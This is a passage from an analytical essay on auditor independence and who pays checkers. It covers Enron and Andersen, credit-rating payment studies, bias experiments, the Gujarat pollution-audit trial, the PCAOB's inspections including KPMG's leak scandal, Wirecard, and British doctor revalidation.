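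The oversight board could do little about it. In 2000 it agreed, at the SEC's request, to investigate whether the big firms were obeying the rules on owning shares in clients. The institute's section for public-company auditors, which controlled the board's money, refused to pay for it. Congress could have learned from this that a body supervising auditors should not depend on them for its budget.

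### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a Houston energy company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. It had used partnerships run or influenced by its own executives to keep debts off its balance sheet and inflate its profits. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms.

Andersen had found some of the problems years earlier. Project On Government Oversight's *Accounting's Big Lie* recounts that during the 1997 audit, Andersen's staff proposed $51 million in corrections, which would have cut Enron's profit for the year from $105 million to $54 million. Enron declined to make them, and Andersen approved the accounts anyway. Andersen told Congress that it had considered the amount too small to matter, since unusual charges had made 1997 a poor year. Auditing practice gave that argument some support, but few investors would have considered nearly half of the year's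 profit insignificant. In DeAngelo's terms, Andersen discovered a problem but failed to report it.

Price Waterhouse missed the fraud at McKesson because it had not made the checks that would have revealed it. Requiring auditors to count or confirm more would not have helped at Enron in 1997, because they already had the figure.

Andersen was earning $25 million a year from auditing Enron and another $27 million from other work for it, and expected the total to reach $100 million. The $52 million was less than 0.6% of the firm's worldwide revenue, which was about $9.3 billion in 2001. If we use Enron's share of revenue as an estimate of its share of future profit, the simple 1/n condition implies that the firm would gain from concealment only if the chance of exposure was below 0.6%, and nobody could reasonably have thought it was that low.

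Enron mattered more to Andersen's Houston office than to the firm as a whole. If the office took in $200 million a year (an invented figure), Enron's share would have been 26%. The share was higher still for David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit. Robert Prentice, a business professor quoted by the Project On Government Oversight, wrote that Duncan's career "essentially hung on the success of Enron". If a client provides nine tenths of a partner's business, the partner gains from staying silent unless the chance of exposure is above 90%.

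So DeAngelo's argument was probably right about Andersen as a whole but wrong about who would make the decision. A large firm's reputation can restrain a local partner only if somebody at the center can overrule that partner. Andersen had people whose job was to protect its reputation, but local partners could overrule them. Carl Bass belonged to a central group that ruled on difficult accounting questions, and he objected to several of Enron's transactions. The Houston team overrode some of his advice, and in March 2001 Andersen removed him from Enron matters after Enron complained about him.

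This does not contradict Reynolds and Francis's finding that local offices were not generally lenient with important clients. An average across more than two thousand companies can show no general leniency even if a few offices behave very badly, and one such office was enough to destroy Andersen.

Andersen may also have learned that exposure did not hurt its business much. In June 2001 it paid the SEC a $7 million penalty over its audits of Waste Management, which had overstated its profits by more than $1 billion, and it kept nearly all its clients. If exposure drives away only 2% of a firm's business instead of all of it, the threshold for Enron rises from 0.56% to 28%. By that calculation, even the firm's leaders might have thought silence was worth the risk.

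In October 2001, as the SEC began asking about Enron, Andersen employees started destroying large numbers of documents. The firm admitted this on January 10, 2002. Prosecutors charged it with obstruction of justice in March, a jury convicted it in June, and by the end of August the firm had stopped auditing public companies. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but the ruling came too late to save the firm.

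Peer review had given no warning. In January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy, Andersen announced that it had passed a recent review by Deloitte. The Public Oversight Board voted that same month to dissolve itself, complaining that the SEC and the big firms had been planning its replacement without consulting it.

### Can anyone measure a lost reputation?

The criminal case against Andersen makes it hard to tell whether clients left because the firm was disgraced. A convicted firm could not go on auditing public companies, so clients had to leave whatever they thought of its work. Researchers have therefore looked at what investors did before the indictment. If investors had lost confidence in Andersen's audits, the shares of its other clients should have fallen when the bad news came out.

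Paul Chaney and Kirk Philipich tested this in *Shredded Reputation* (2002). They used an event study, which estimates how far a share moved beyond what the market as a whole would predict:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return),

where a and b come from the share's past behavior. In the three days after Andersen admitted destroying documents, its other large clients fell by an average of about 2% more than expected. Clients of the Houston office fell further. Chaney and Philipich concluded that investors had marked down the quality of Andersen's audits, especially those from the office that had audited Enron.

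Karen Nelson, Richard Price and Brian Rountree challenged this in 2008. Other bad news had reached the market in the same few days and hit energy companies particularly hard. Andersen audited an unusually large number of these companies, especially in Houston. Suppose energy shares fall by 6% and all others by 1%. If energy companies make up 20% of Andersen's clients and 5% of its rivals' clients, the average falls are 2% and 1.25%. Andersen's clients would appear to have suffered more because of their auditor, even if investors had given no thought to auditors. When Nelson and her colleagues allowed for such differences, they found little sign that Andersen's reputation had affected its clients' share prices.

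The challenge is strong, and it weakens the Houston result most, because Andersen's energy clients were concentrated there. But it does not show that investors were indifferent to who audited a company. Enron's troubles had been in the news since October, so share prices may have adjusted gradually before Andersen's admission, and an event study of three days in January would miss that. Even a clear fall would have been ambiguous. American investors can sue auditors, so the shares of Andersen's clients could have fallen because shareholders worried that a ruined Andersen could no longer pay damages, even if nobody doubted the clients' accounts.

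Investors in Japan rarely sued auditors, so a Japanese case avoids that complication. Douglas Skinner and Suraj Srinivasan studied one in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (2012). ChuoAoyama, one of the country's largest audit firms, had audited Kanebo, a cosmetics company whose managers had committed a huge accounting fraud. In May 2006 the Japanese regulator ordered ChuoAoyama to suspend most of its auditing for two months. About a quarter of its clients left. Larger companies and those with more room to grow, which had the most to gain from investors' confidence, were more likely to leave.

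This is better evidence that reputation matters to clients than the share prices in the Andersen case. But some companies may have left only to avoid the disruption of a suspension, and three quarters of the clients stayed. If a firm with 100 equal clients would lose only a quarter of them, its 1/n threshold rises from 1% to 4%.

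## Who pays the checker: evidence from 1970 to 2013

Enron's fees may have corrupted Arthur Andersen's judgment, but we can't know how the 1997 audit would have gone if someone else had paid for it. To isolate the effect of who pays, researchers need cases where the payer changed and little else did. One such case occurred at the credit-rating agencies in the 1970s.

### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

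A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, from AAA down to D. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), the two agencies that dominated the American market, used to charge investors for their ratings, which only worked if subscribers did not share them. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, note that the agencies stopped charging investors in the early 1970s, just as cheap photocopying spread. Moody's began charging issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. Investors now got ratings free, and the agencies depended for income on companies that could borrow more cheaply if their ratings were high.

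The four-year gap between the switches made a comparison possible. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, looked at bonds that both agencies had rated. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. In outline, the calculation is

effect of the switch = (S&P − Moody's, after 1974) − (S&P − Moody's, before 1974).

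Subtracting Moody's rating of the same bond removes the effect of anything that made the bond safer or made both agencies more generous. After this subtraction, S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the increase saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest, in 1974 dollars.

Payment probably did influence S&P's ratings, though not by much. The ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or had lower credit quality, where the agency or the issuer had most to gain. Companies that pay for a rating also give the agency private information, which might have justified higher ratings, but this does not readily explain why only those bonds' ratings rose. The comparison does not show which set of ratings was more accurate, since S&P may have been too harsh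 before 1974.

Long relationships seem to have a similar effect. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies that had stayed with an agency longer had better ratings than similar companies, but defaulted just as often. Investors paid less for their bonds than the ratings alone would suggest, so some investors evidently allowed for the bias. Regulators could not do this so easily, because many rules on what banks, insurers and pension funds may hold refer to the rating itself.

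Because of those rules, investors may also be unwilling to pay for stricter ratings. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, a smaller agency that charged investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. An insurer that wants a high-yielding bond may welcome an inflated rating because it can then hold the bond without setting aside more capital.

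### A third rating agency

Becker and Milbourn used the growth of a third agency, Fitch, to test whether competition improved ratings, as many policymakers had hoped. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but its share grew faster in some industries than in others. In industries where its share grew more, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became less closely related to the bonds' market yields.

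Ratings also became worse at predicting default as Fitch's market share grew. In one version of the analysis, companies with "speculative" ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with the safer "investment grade" ratings when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation resembles DeAngelo's "collateral bond". Suppose an agency can gain $1 million by inflating a rating but would lose future profits worth $100 million if the public found out. Inflating the rating is profitable only if the chance of exposure is below 1%. If a new competitor halves those future profits, the threshold rises to 2%. Exposure is also slow, because agencies first rate many bonds ten or twenty years before repayment is due.

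Moody's and S&P rate nearly all corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays, so issuers shopping around for the most generous agency can't explain much here. But issuers of mortgage-backed securities, which the study left out, could avoid an agency by withholding the information it needed, so they controlled who rated their securities as well as the fee.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute the finding that competition made ratings worse. Because Fitch did not enter industries at random, they allowed for unobserved differences between industries, and then found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. Research on government bonds is mixed too. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after DBRS,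 another agency, did. The evidence that competition makes ratings worse is therefore weaker than the evidence about payment, but none of these studies gives much reason to expect more competitors to make issuer-paid ratings stricter in general.

### Bias without dishonesty

An analyst who inflates a rating to keep a client does so knowingly. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 1997, argued that a bigger problem than deliberate distortion was honest professionals whose judgment leaned toward whoever had hired them. If so, fines and the threat of exposure would be less effective deterrents, because people who believe their own reports do not think they have anything to hide.

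Max Bazerman and George Loewenstein, who co-wrote that article, later joined Don Moore in describing an experiment in which students simulated the sale of a company. The researchers offered the students playing the seller's auditors a reward for valuing the company accurately, but these students still valued it 30% higher than other groups did, according to the business magazine CFO. The researchers also gave five short auditing cases to 139 auditors and concluded that accountants had the same self-serving bias (Accounting Today's *Paper's findings not new to profession*).

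The reward for accuracy matters because a student who privately thought the company was worth $10 million, and said $13 million only to help the seller, should have gone back to $10 million when paid to be accurate. In later experiments, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman compared people's public statements with their private judgments (*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, 2010). Being on one side influenced both, even when people had a clear incentive to be objective. The researchers concluded that participants believed their own biased assessments. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals can become compromised without noticing, which is one way capture could happen.

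These experiments are good evidence that taking a side can distort a sincere judgment, but the 30% figure does not measure how far real auditors err. Unlike the students in the simulated sale, auditors have licenses to lose and colleagues who review their work, either of which might restrain their bias. But they may have clients worth millions of dollars a year, which might increase it. Valuing a company is also largely a matter of opinion, which leaves more room for bias than counting the stock in a warehouse.

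Disclosing a conflict of interest may not prevent biased advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that disclosure might even increase bias, partly because advisers who have admitted a conflict feel freer to give slanted advice (Decision Science News).

The 1997 article called objectivity "psychologically impossible" for auditors under existing arrangements. *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* described this conclusion as extreme. An experiment in India later changed the arrangements to test whether auditors' reports would change too.

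### The Gujarat pollution audits

In 1996 the high court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, ordered plants with high pollution potential to have outside auditors measure their emissions every year and report to the state's pollution board. The plants chose and paid the auditors. An audit firm could serve a plant for no more than three years in a row and could lose its certification for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the necessary visits and laboratory tests cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

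Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random for the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
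- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

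Near the end, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. For particles in smoke, the auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, but 59% were over it in the back-checks. The auditors had reported 73% of plants as between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% in the back-checks. They had apparently invented believable figures just under the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

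The new system reduced such false readings by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new one. The improvement therefore did not come from better auditors joining the new system. These auditors could largely overcome whatever bias they had when their incentives changed.

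Plants in the new system then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. These plants had the most to fear from honest reports, since the board threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

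The size of the improvement depends partly on a few very dirty plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They tentatively valued the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, but warned that these figures relied on strong assumptions.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, and there were too few plants to test each change separately. The fee itself changed in two ways, since it came from a central pool and was nearly twice the usual price. The higher price alone is unlikely to have been enough. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more than usual, but taking proper readings cost them about 26,000 more, so they would still have made more money by inventing the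 readings.

The parts probably also depended on one another. If plants had still chosen their auditors, lenient auditors would have won business even if a central pool paid the fees. If the researchers had assigned auditors at random but kept the old price, the auditors could not have afforded to take the readings. And without back-checks, a plant could have secretly paid its auditor for a favorable report.

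A simple calculation shows what back-checks add. Suppose a plant offers an auditor a bribe B for a false reading, there is a 20% chance that somebody repeats the reading, and an auditor who is caught loses F. The bribe is a bad deal for the auditor when

0.2 × F > B, which is to say when F > 5B.

The auditor must stand to lose more than 100,000 rupees, or over two years' fees from that plant, to be deterred from taking a bribe of 20,000. No penalty is large enough if nobody repeats a reading and the fraud cannot be discovered any other way.

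When the bonuses began, reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other plants, which suggests that auditors became more honest. However, the researchers had also just used the first year's readings to show auditors how they would measure accuracy, and this feedback may have contributed to the increase.

In January 2015 the board adopted random assignment and fixed fees, but by 2019 it had not introduced on-site back-checks, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The board is therefore running a version that the experiment never tested. LiveLaw's *Green Audits* reports that India's 2025 national audit rules assign auditors at random, but Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that plants can still hire auditors themselves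 and that the rules do not address the resulting conflict of interest.

### Peanuts and breast implants

Two well-known failures outside the research literature fit the same pattern, although neither isolates the effect of payment.

In 2008 AIB International, a private food-safety auditor, rated a Peanut Corporation of America factory in Blakely, Georgia, "superior". The peanut company had paid for the audit, and customers such as Kellogg relied on it. Later that year salmonella in the company's products started an outbreak that made more than 700 people ill and may have contributed to nine deaths.

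Nestlé had sent its own inspectors to the company's plants in 2002 and 2006, and had refused to buy from it both times. Nestlé, which would have had to recall its own products if the peanuts were contaminated, reached the opposite conclusion from an auditor working for the seller. But the inspections took place in different years, and only one of Nestlé's was at Blakely. AIB's auditor also reportedly did not know that peanuts could easily carry salmonella, so in DeAngelo's terms he may have failed to find the problem, whether or not he would have reported it.

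The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. European rules let manufacturers choose and pay a private certifier, and PIP used TÜV Rheinland, a German firm. TÜV's inspectors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and PIP hid the industrial silicone from them. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants.

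In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the devices or examine a manufacturer's business records, but had to act if they had evidence that something was wrong. English judges had reached a similar decision about auditors in the Kingston Cotton Mill case in 1896. Yet a laboratory could have checked the implants fairly easily by buying some and analyzing the gel.

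People remember these cases because the checks failed badly, so the cases are not evidence of how often certifiers paid by manufacturers make mistakes.

### When the audited party can safely pay

It would be hard to stop audited companies from paying for audits. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly. But a company can pay for an audit without controlling it. Research funds supplied the central pool in the Gujarat experiment, whereas plants in the state now pay a fixed price for an auditor that the board's software picks at random (J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*). Raji, Xu and colleagues likewise argue in *Outsider Oversight* (2022) that both the selection and the payment of auditors need to be independent.

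The evidence suggests that letting the audited party pay is tolerable if it cannot choose or dismiss the auditor, or change the fee when it dislikes the result. The fee also has to cover the cost of doing the work properly. Somebody independent should repeat part of the work without warning, and an auditor caught making a false report should lose more than it could expect to gain from making one. Few checkers meet all these conditions. UL depended on manufacturers' fees and did not meet them all, but its clients had few other laboratories to choose from, and insurers helped oversee its tests.

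Taking the choice of auditor away from the company has a drawback, because every new auditor has to learn how the company works. This matters little for measuring smoke from a boiler but a great deal for auditing a multinational bank, and it would matter for a pool that paid AI evaluators. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. But a longer assignment gives an auditor more time to grow close to the company, and Mählmann found evidence that rating agencies became more generous to clients they had known for longer.

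## Inspecting the inspectors, 2002 to 2026

After Enron, Congress let companies keep paying their auditors but ended the system in which audit firms reviewed one another. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), much as Metcalf's Senate subcommittee had recommended in the 1970s. The Act also restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to their audit clients, and required a committee of the company's directors, instead of its managers, to choose the auditor.

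The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation that the SEC supervises. It registers the firms that audit American public companies, writes auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and can discipline them. Only two of its five board members may be certified public accountants. Public companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so audit firms cannot cut off its money, as they did to the old Public Oversight Board. But the SEC appoints the members and approves the budget. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024) includes an idea from public comments for a similar board for AI, which would train auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest.

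Inspectors visit firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller firms at least once every three years. *The unintended consequences of the frequency of PCAOB inspection* (2016) linked more frequent inspection to more rigorous decisions by small and midsize firms. Inspectors choose most audits for their risk and some at random, then read the auditors' working papers on the difficult parts, such as revenue, rather than repeat the whole audit. In 2024 they reviewed parts of 803 public-company audits at 171 firms, according to the PCAOB.

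The PCAOB publishes a report on each firm it inspects, but leaves out the names of the clients whose audits were deficient. A shareholder can learn that a firm did three poor audits, but not whether one of them was of a company they own shares in. By law, the PCAOB also keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm addresses them within a year. The PCAOB's *Looking to the Future* defends this secrecy as an incentive to improve. It probably is one, but it leaves investors knowing less about the firms with the most serious problems.

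### Did inspection improve audits?

Every auditor of an American public company is open to inspection, so researchers had to look abroad for auditors who were not. The PCAOB is also supposed to inspect the auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, but some governments, including China's until 2022, refused to let it. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not. Those open to inspection warned more often that clients might fail and reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls more often, and their clients manipulated earnings less. The two groups had shown no visible difference before inspections began, which makes it less likely that the inspected auditors were better to start with. The effect also appeared in countries that already had an audit regulator.

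Shroff (2015), in *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, separated the effect of an auditor's inspection from the effect of people knowing about it. The study covered foreign companies that had no American listing but shared an auditor with a company that did. Shroff matched them with similar companies in the same country whose auditors the PCAOB had no reason to inspect. On average, 863 days passed between an inspection and the publication of its report.

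The companies' accounts became more reliable soon after the inspection, but their borrowing and investment did not change until the report was published. Their long-term debt then rose by about 11.5% and their investment by about 10.9%, compared with the matched companies. The effect was larger for companies that were short of finance and for those with less famous auditors. Lenders apparently responded to the news of the inspection, since the accounts had improved earlier. In O'Neill's terms, the auditors became more trustworthy about two years before they became more trusted. Shroff expected smaller effects in the United States, where regulation was already stricter.

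*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) compared harsh inspection reports on American audit firms with mild ones. Auditors of larger companies must state whether the client's internal controls work. These controls are procedures that keep accounts accurate, such as having a second person approve payments. DeFond and Lennox calculated the share of each firm's inspected audits in which the work on internal controls was deficient. They then looked at whether the firm found more faulty controls among its clients afterwards, allowing for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in the same year.

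When the deficiency rate went from the 10th percentile to the 90th, the predicted chance that a client would receive an adverse opinion on its controls rose from 2.0% to 5.2%. Two findings suggest that firms weren't just becoming harsher to please the inspectors. Clients whose accounts were misstated became more likely to receive adverse opinions, and the inspectors had criticized how firms tested controls but never the opinions they reached. Audit fees also rose at the firms that the PCAOB inspected every year, as one would expect if those firms were doing more work.

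American firms responded even though bad inspection reports did not significantly reduce their market share, according to earlier research cited by DeFond and Lennox. But a bad inspection can harm the pay and promotion prospects of the auditors responsible. This may be the PCAOB's main advantage over reputation alone, which did not restrain Arthur Andersen's partner in Houston.

### KPMG and the stolen lists

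Inspection works only if firms do not know which audits the inspectors will read. KPMG learned which ones by hiring PCAOB employees who brought confidential plans with them or got them from former colleagues. The Project On Government Oversight's *What the U.K. Can Learn from the U.S. Experience with Audit Reform* says that Brian Sweet more than doubled his pay by moving from inspecting KPMG to working for it. In 2017 Jeffrey Wada, who was still at the PCAOB, wrote in an email, "I am now trying to sell myself to KPMG." The firm used the plans to improve the files inspectors were about to open. It later admitted wrongdoing and paid the SEC $50 million.

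Suppose a quarter of a firm's 1,000 audits are deficient and inspectors plan to read 50. They should find 12 or 13 deficient audits. If the firm learns in advance which 50 they will read, it can fix those files and earn a perfect report, while more than 230 deficient audits remain. A leak therefore does more damage than a lenient inspector, because it makes the published result falsely reassuring.

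The PCAOB cannot easily avoid hiring from the firms it inspects, because few other people know how to read an audit file. In November 2019, more than 40% of its employees seemed to have worked for the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), judging by their online profiles. More than 160 people had moved from the PCAOB to the Big Four.

The PCAOB had also rarely punished the firms. By 2019 it had cited the Big Four for 808 seriously deficient audits in its reports, but its published enforcement cases covered only 21 audits. It fined the four firms a total of $6.5 million over 16 years. Most deficiencies may not have deserved a fine, but a partner could still reasonably have expected to avoid one.

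### Wirecard

In June 2020 Wirecard, a German payments company, admitted that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash in Philippine bank accounts probably did not exist. EY had audited the company for about a decade. For several years, EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee as evidence of large balances, instead of confirming them directly with the bank that supposedly held the money. American auditors had learned to distrust that kind of evidence eight decades earlier, after the McKesson & Robbins fraud.

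Germany had its own audit oversight body, but journalists at the *Financial Times* and investors betting against the shares did far more to expose Wirecard. In 2019 the financial regulator responded to them by temporarily banning such bets and filing a criminal complaint against two of the journalists. The head of the audit oversight body lost his job after disclosing that he had traded Wirecard shares while his office was looking into EY's work. In 2023 the body fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new clients that were listed companies or otherwise of public importance.

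An overseer that samples audits will miss most individual frauds, so Wirecard is weak evidence against inspection in general. It is better evidence against relying on official inspectors alone. The journalists and investors had no access to EY's files, but they had no relationship with EY or Wirecard to protect.

### Does inspection encourage box-ticking?

Michael Power, a British accounting professor, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that checking had spread through public life faster than the evidence that it worked. Checkers increasingly examined an organization's control systems instead of the work itself, and organizations put their effort into producing auditable records. Power called the results "rituals of verification", which may reassure outsiders without changing the underlying work, or may even take time away from it.

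Many auditors say PCAOB inspections have this fault. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017), the published version of DeFond and Lennox's study, cites interviews in which auditors said that inspectors mostly recorded differences of professional judgment. Christina Ho, a former board member, complained that the emphasis was on proving compliance with procedures instead of finding problems in the accounts (Thomson Reuters' *Former PCAOB board member calls for sweeping reforms to audit regulator*). The PCAOB answers that it cites auditors only when they had too little evidence, and that it accepts other persuasive proof of work they forgot to write down.

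DeFond and Lennox's results are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the complaint, because firms that only filled in more forms would not have identified more companies with misstated accounts. Some paperwork is also unavoidable, since an inspector who arrives a year later can check only what the auditor recorded. But inspectors can reward good records more easily than good judgment, and no study of control opinions can rule out that auditors became worse at things nobody inspected.

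### Reading a deficiency rate

The most quoted figure in an inspection report is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the newest rates, which the PCAOB published in August 2026.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
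|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% | 256 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |

In its report on Deloitte, PCAOB (2026) explains that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong, so the 8% is not the share of companies with false accounts. An auditor who never counted the stock has done a deficient audit even if all the stock was there. An auditor may also make the opposite mistake, gathering plenty of evidence but keeping quiet about what it shows.

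Inspectors deliberately choose risky audits, so the 8% is also not the deficiency rate for all of the Big Four's audits. Suppose 30% of a firm's risky audits and 5% of its routine audits are deficient, and a tenth of its audits are risky. Then 7.5% of all its audits are deficient. If risky audits make up 80% of the inspected sample, the reported rate will be 25%. If inspectors then reduce that share to 40%, the reported rate will fall to 15%, although the firm's work is no better.

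Small differences between firms mean little. KPMG had eight deficient audits and Deloitte had three, but even with random samples, two equally good firms would differ by five or more about 15% of the time. BDO had ten deficient audits out of 29, however, which is hard to attribute to chance. The rates are most useful for tracking one firm over several years, provided the inspectors' methods and strictness stay the same.

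### The PCAOB after the attempt to abolish it

The inspectors may not have stayed as strict in 2025. That spring, Republicans in the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have closed the PCAOB, moved its duties to the SEC and ended the fee that paid for them (CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Chair 'Deeply Troubled' By GOP's Plans to Shutter U.S. Audit Regulator*). The Senate removed the provision, so the PCAOB survived.

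The SEC then changed the PCAOB's leadership. The chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025. The PCAOB completed 28 disciplinary actions against auditors that year before she left and five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity*. In December the board cut its 2026 budget by 9%, to $362.1 million, and its members' pay by about half (Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025)). The SEC replaced every board member but one. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor (JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*).

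In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed dropping a rule that requires the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). But it still enforces its rules, and in November it created five specialist enforcement units (Prickett 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). That month it also adopted a plan for 2026 to 2030 and a 2027 budget of $350 million, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

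George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, suspects that the changes affected the inspection results. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he points out that if the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's rate would have been 14% to 17% in 2025, about double the 8% the PCAOB reported. The odds that EY's improvement was due to chance were about 1 in 6,000. A firm can challenge draft findings before the board and then ask the SEC to review them, and both steps are secret. The PCAOB's reports on Deloitte and KPMG are dated May 21, but its report on EY, the most improved firm, is dated July 22. Kramer thinks the most likely reason for the two-month gap is that the board changed some findings.

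The suspicion is reasonable, but Kramer admits there is no direct evidence for it. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Rates had already fallen in 2024 under the previous, tougher leadership. The PCAOB's acting chair reported further improvement in preliminary findings for 2025, before Logothetis took office (Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025)). The Big Four's rate was also as low as 12% in 2020. Still, an outsider now has to judge whether the inspector is reliable before learning anything from the inspection. Kramer suggests that companies' audit committees ask their auditors for the draft findings, which the firms are free to share.

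In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, Logothetis argued in June 2026 that inspectors learn too little about a whole firm from a sample of audits chosen without statistical methods. He also wants inspections to concentrate on firms' quality-control systems, with individual files as supporting evidence. His best example is Andersen, whose local office could ignore the firm's own experts. Inspectors might have noticed that if they had asked who could overrule whom. But Power worried about checking the system instead of the work, and KPMG had a department responsible for audit quality when its staff were using stolen lists. The plan looks sensible only if inspectors keep reading enough files to discover when a firm has documented a good system but mostly doesn't follow it.

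### Periodic checks on British doctors

British doctors lost much of their power to regulate themselves in the same years. The General Medical Council (GMC), which doctors dominated, had kept the medical register since 1858. Once registered, a doctor could practice until retirement without another check unless somebody complained.

Two scandals discredited this arrangement. A public inquiry reported in 2001 that 30 to 35 more babies died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical English unit. An anesthetist, Stephen Bolsin, had noticed the high death rate and raised the alarm years earlier. The hospital had the figures, but it was unclear whose job it was to act on them. The inquiry recommended revalidation, which would require all doctors to show periodically that they were still fit to practice.

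The other scandal concerned Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester. A court convicted him in 2000 of murdering 15 patients, and an inquiry under the judge Janet Smith identified 215 victims. In 2004 Smith criticized the GMC for putting doctors' interests ahead of patients'. She also found that its plan for revalidation, which relied on routine appraisals, would not really test whether a doctor was competent. The government postponed the plan and later ended doctors' majority on the GMC's council. From 2009, half the members were lay people.

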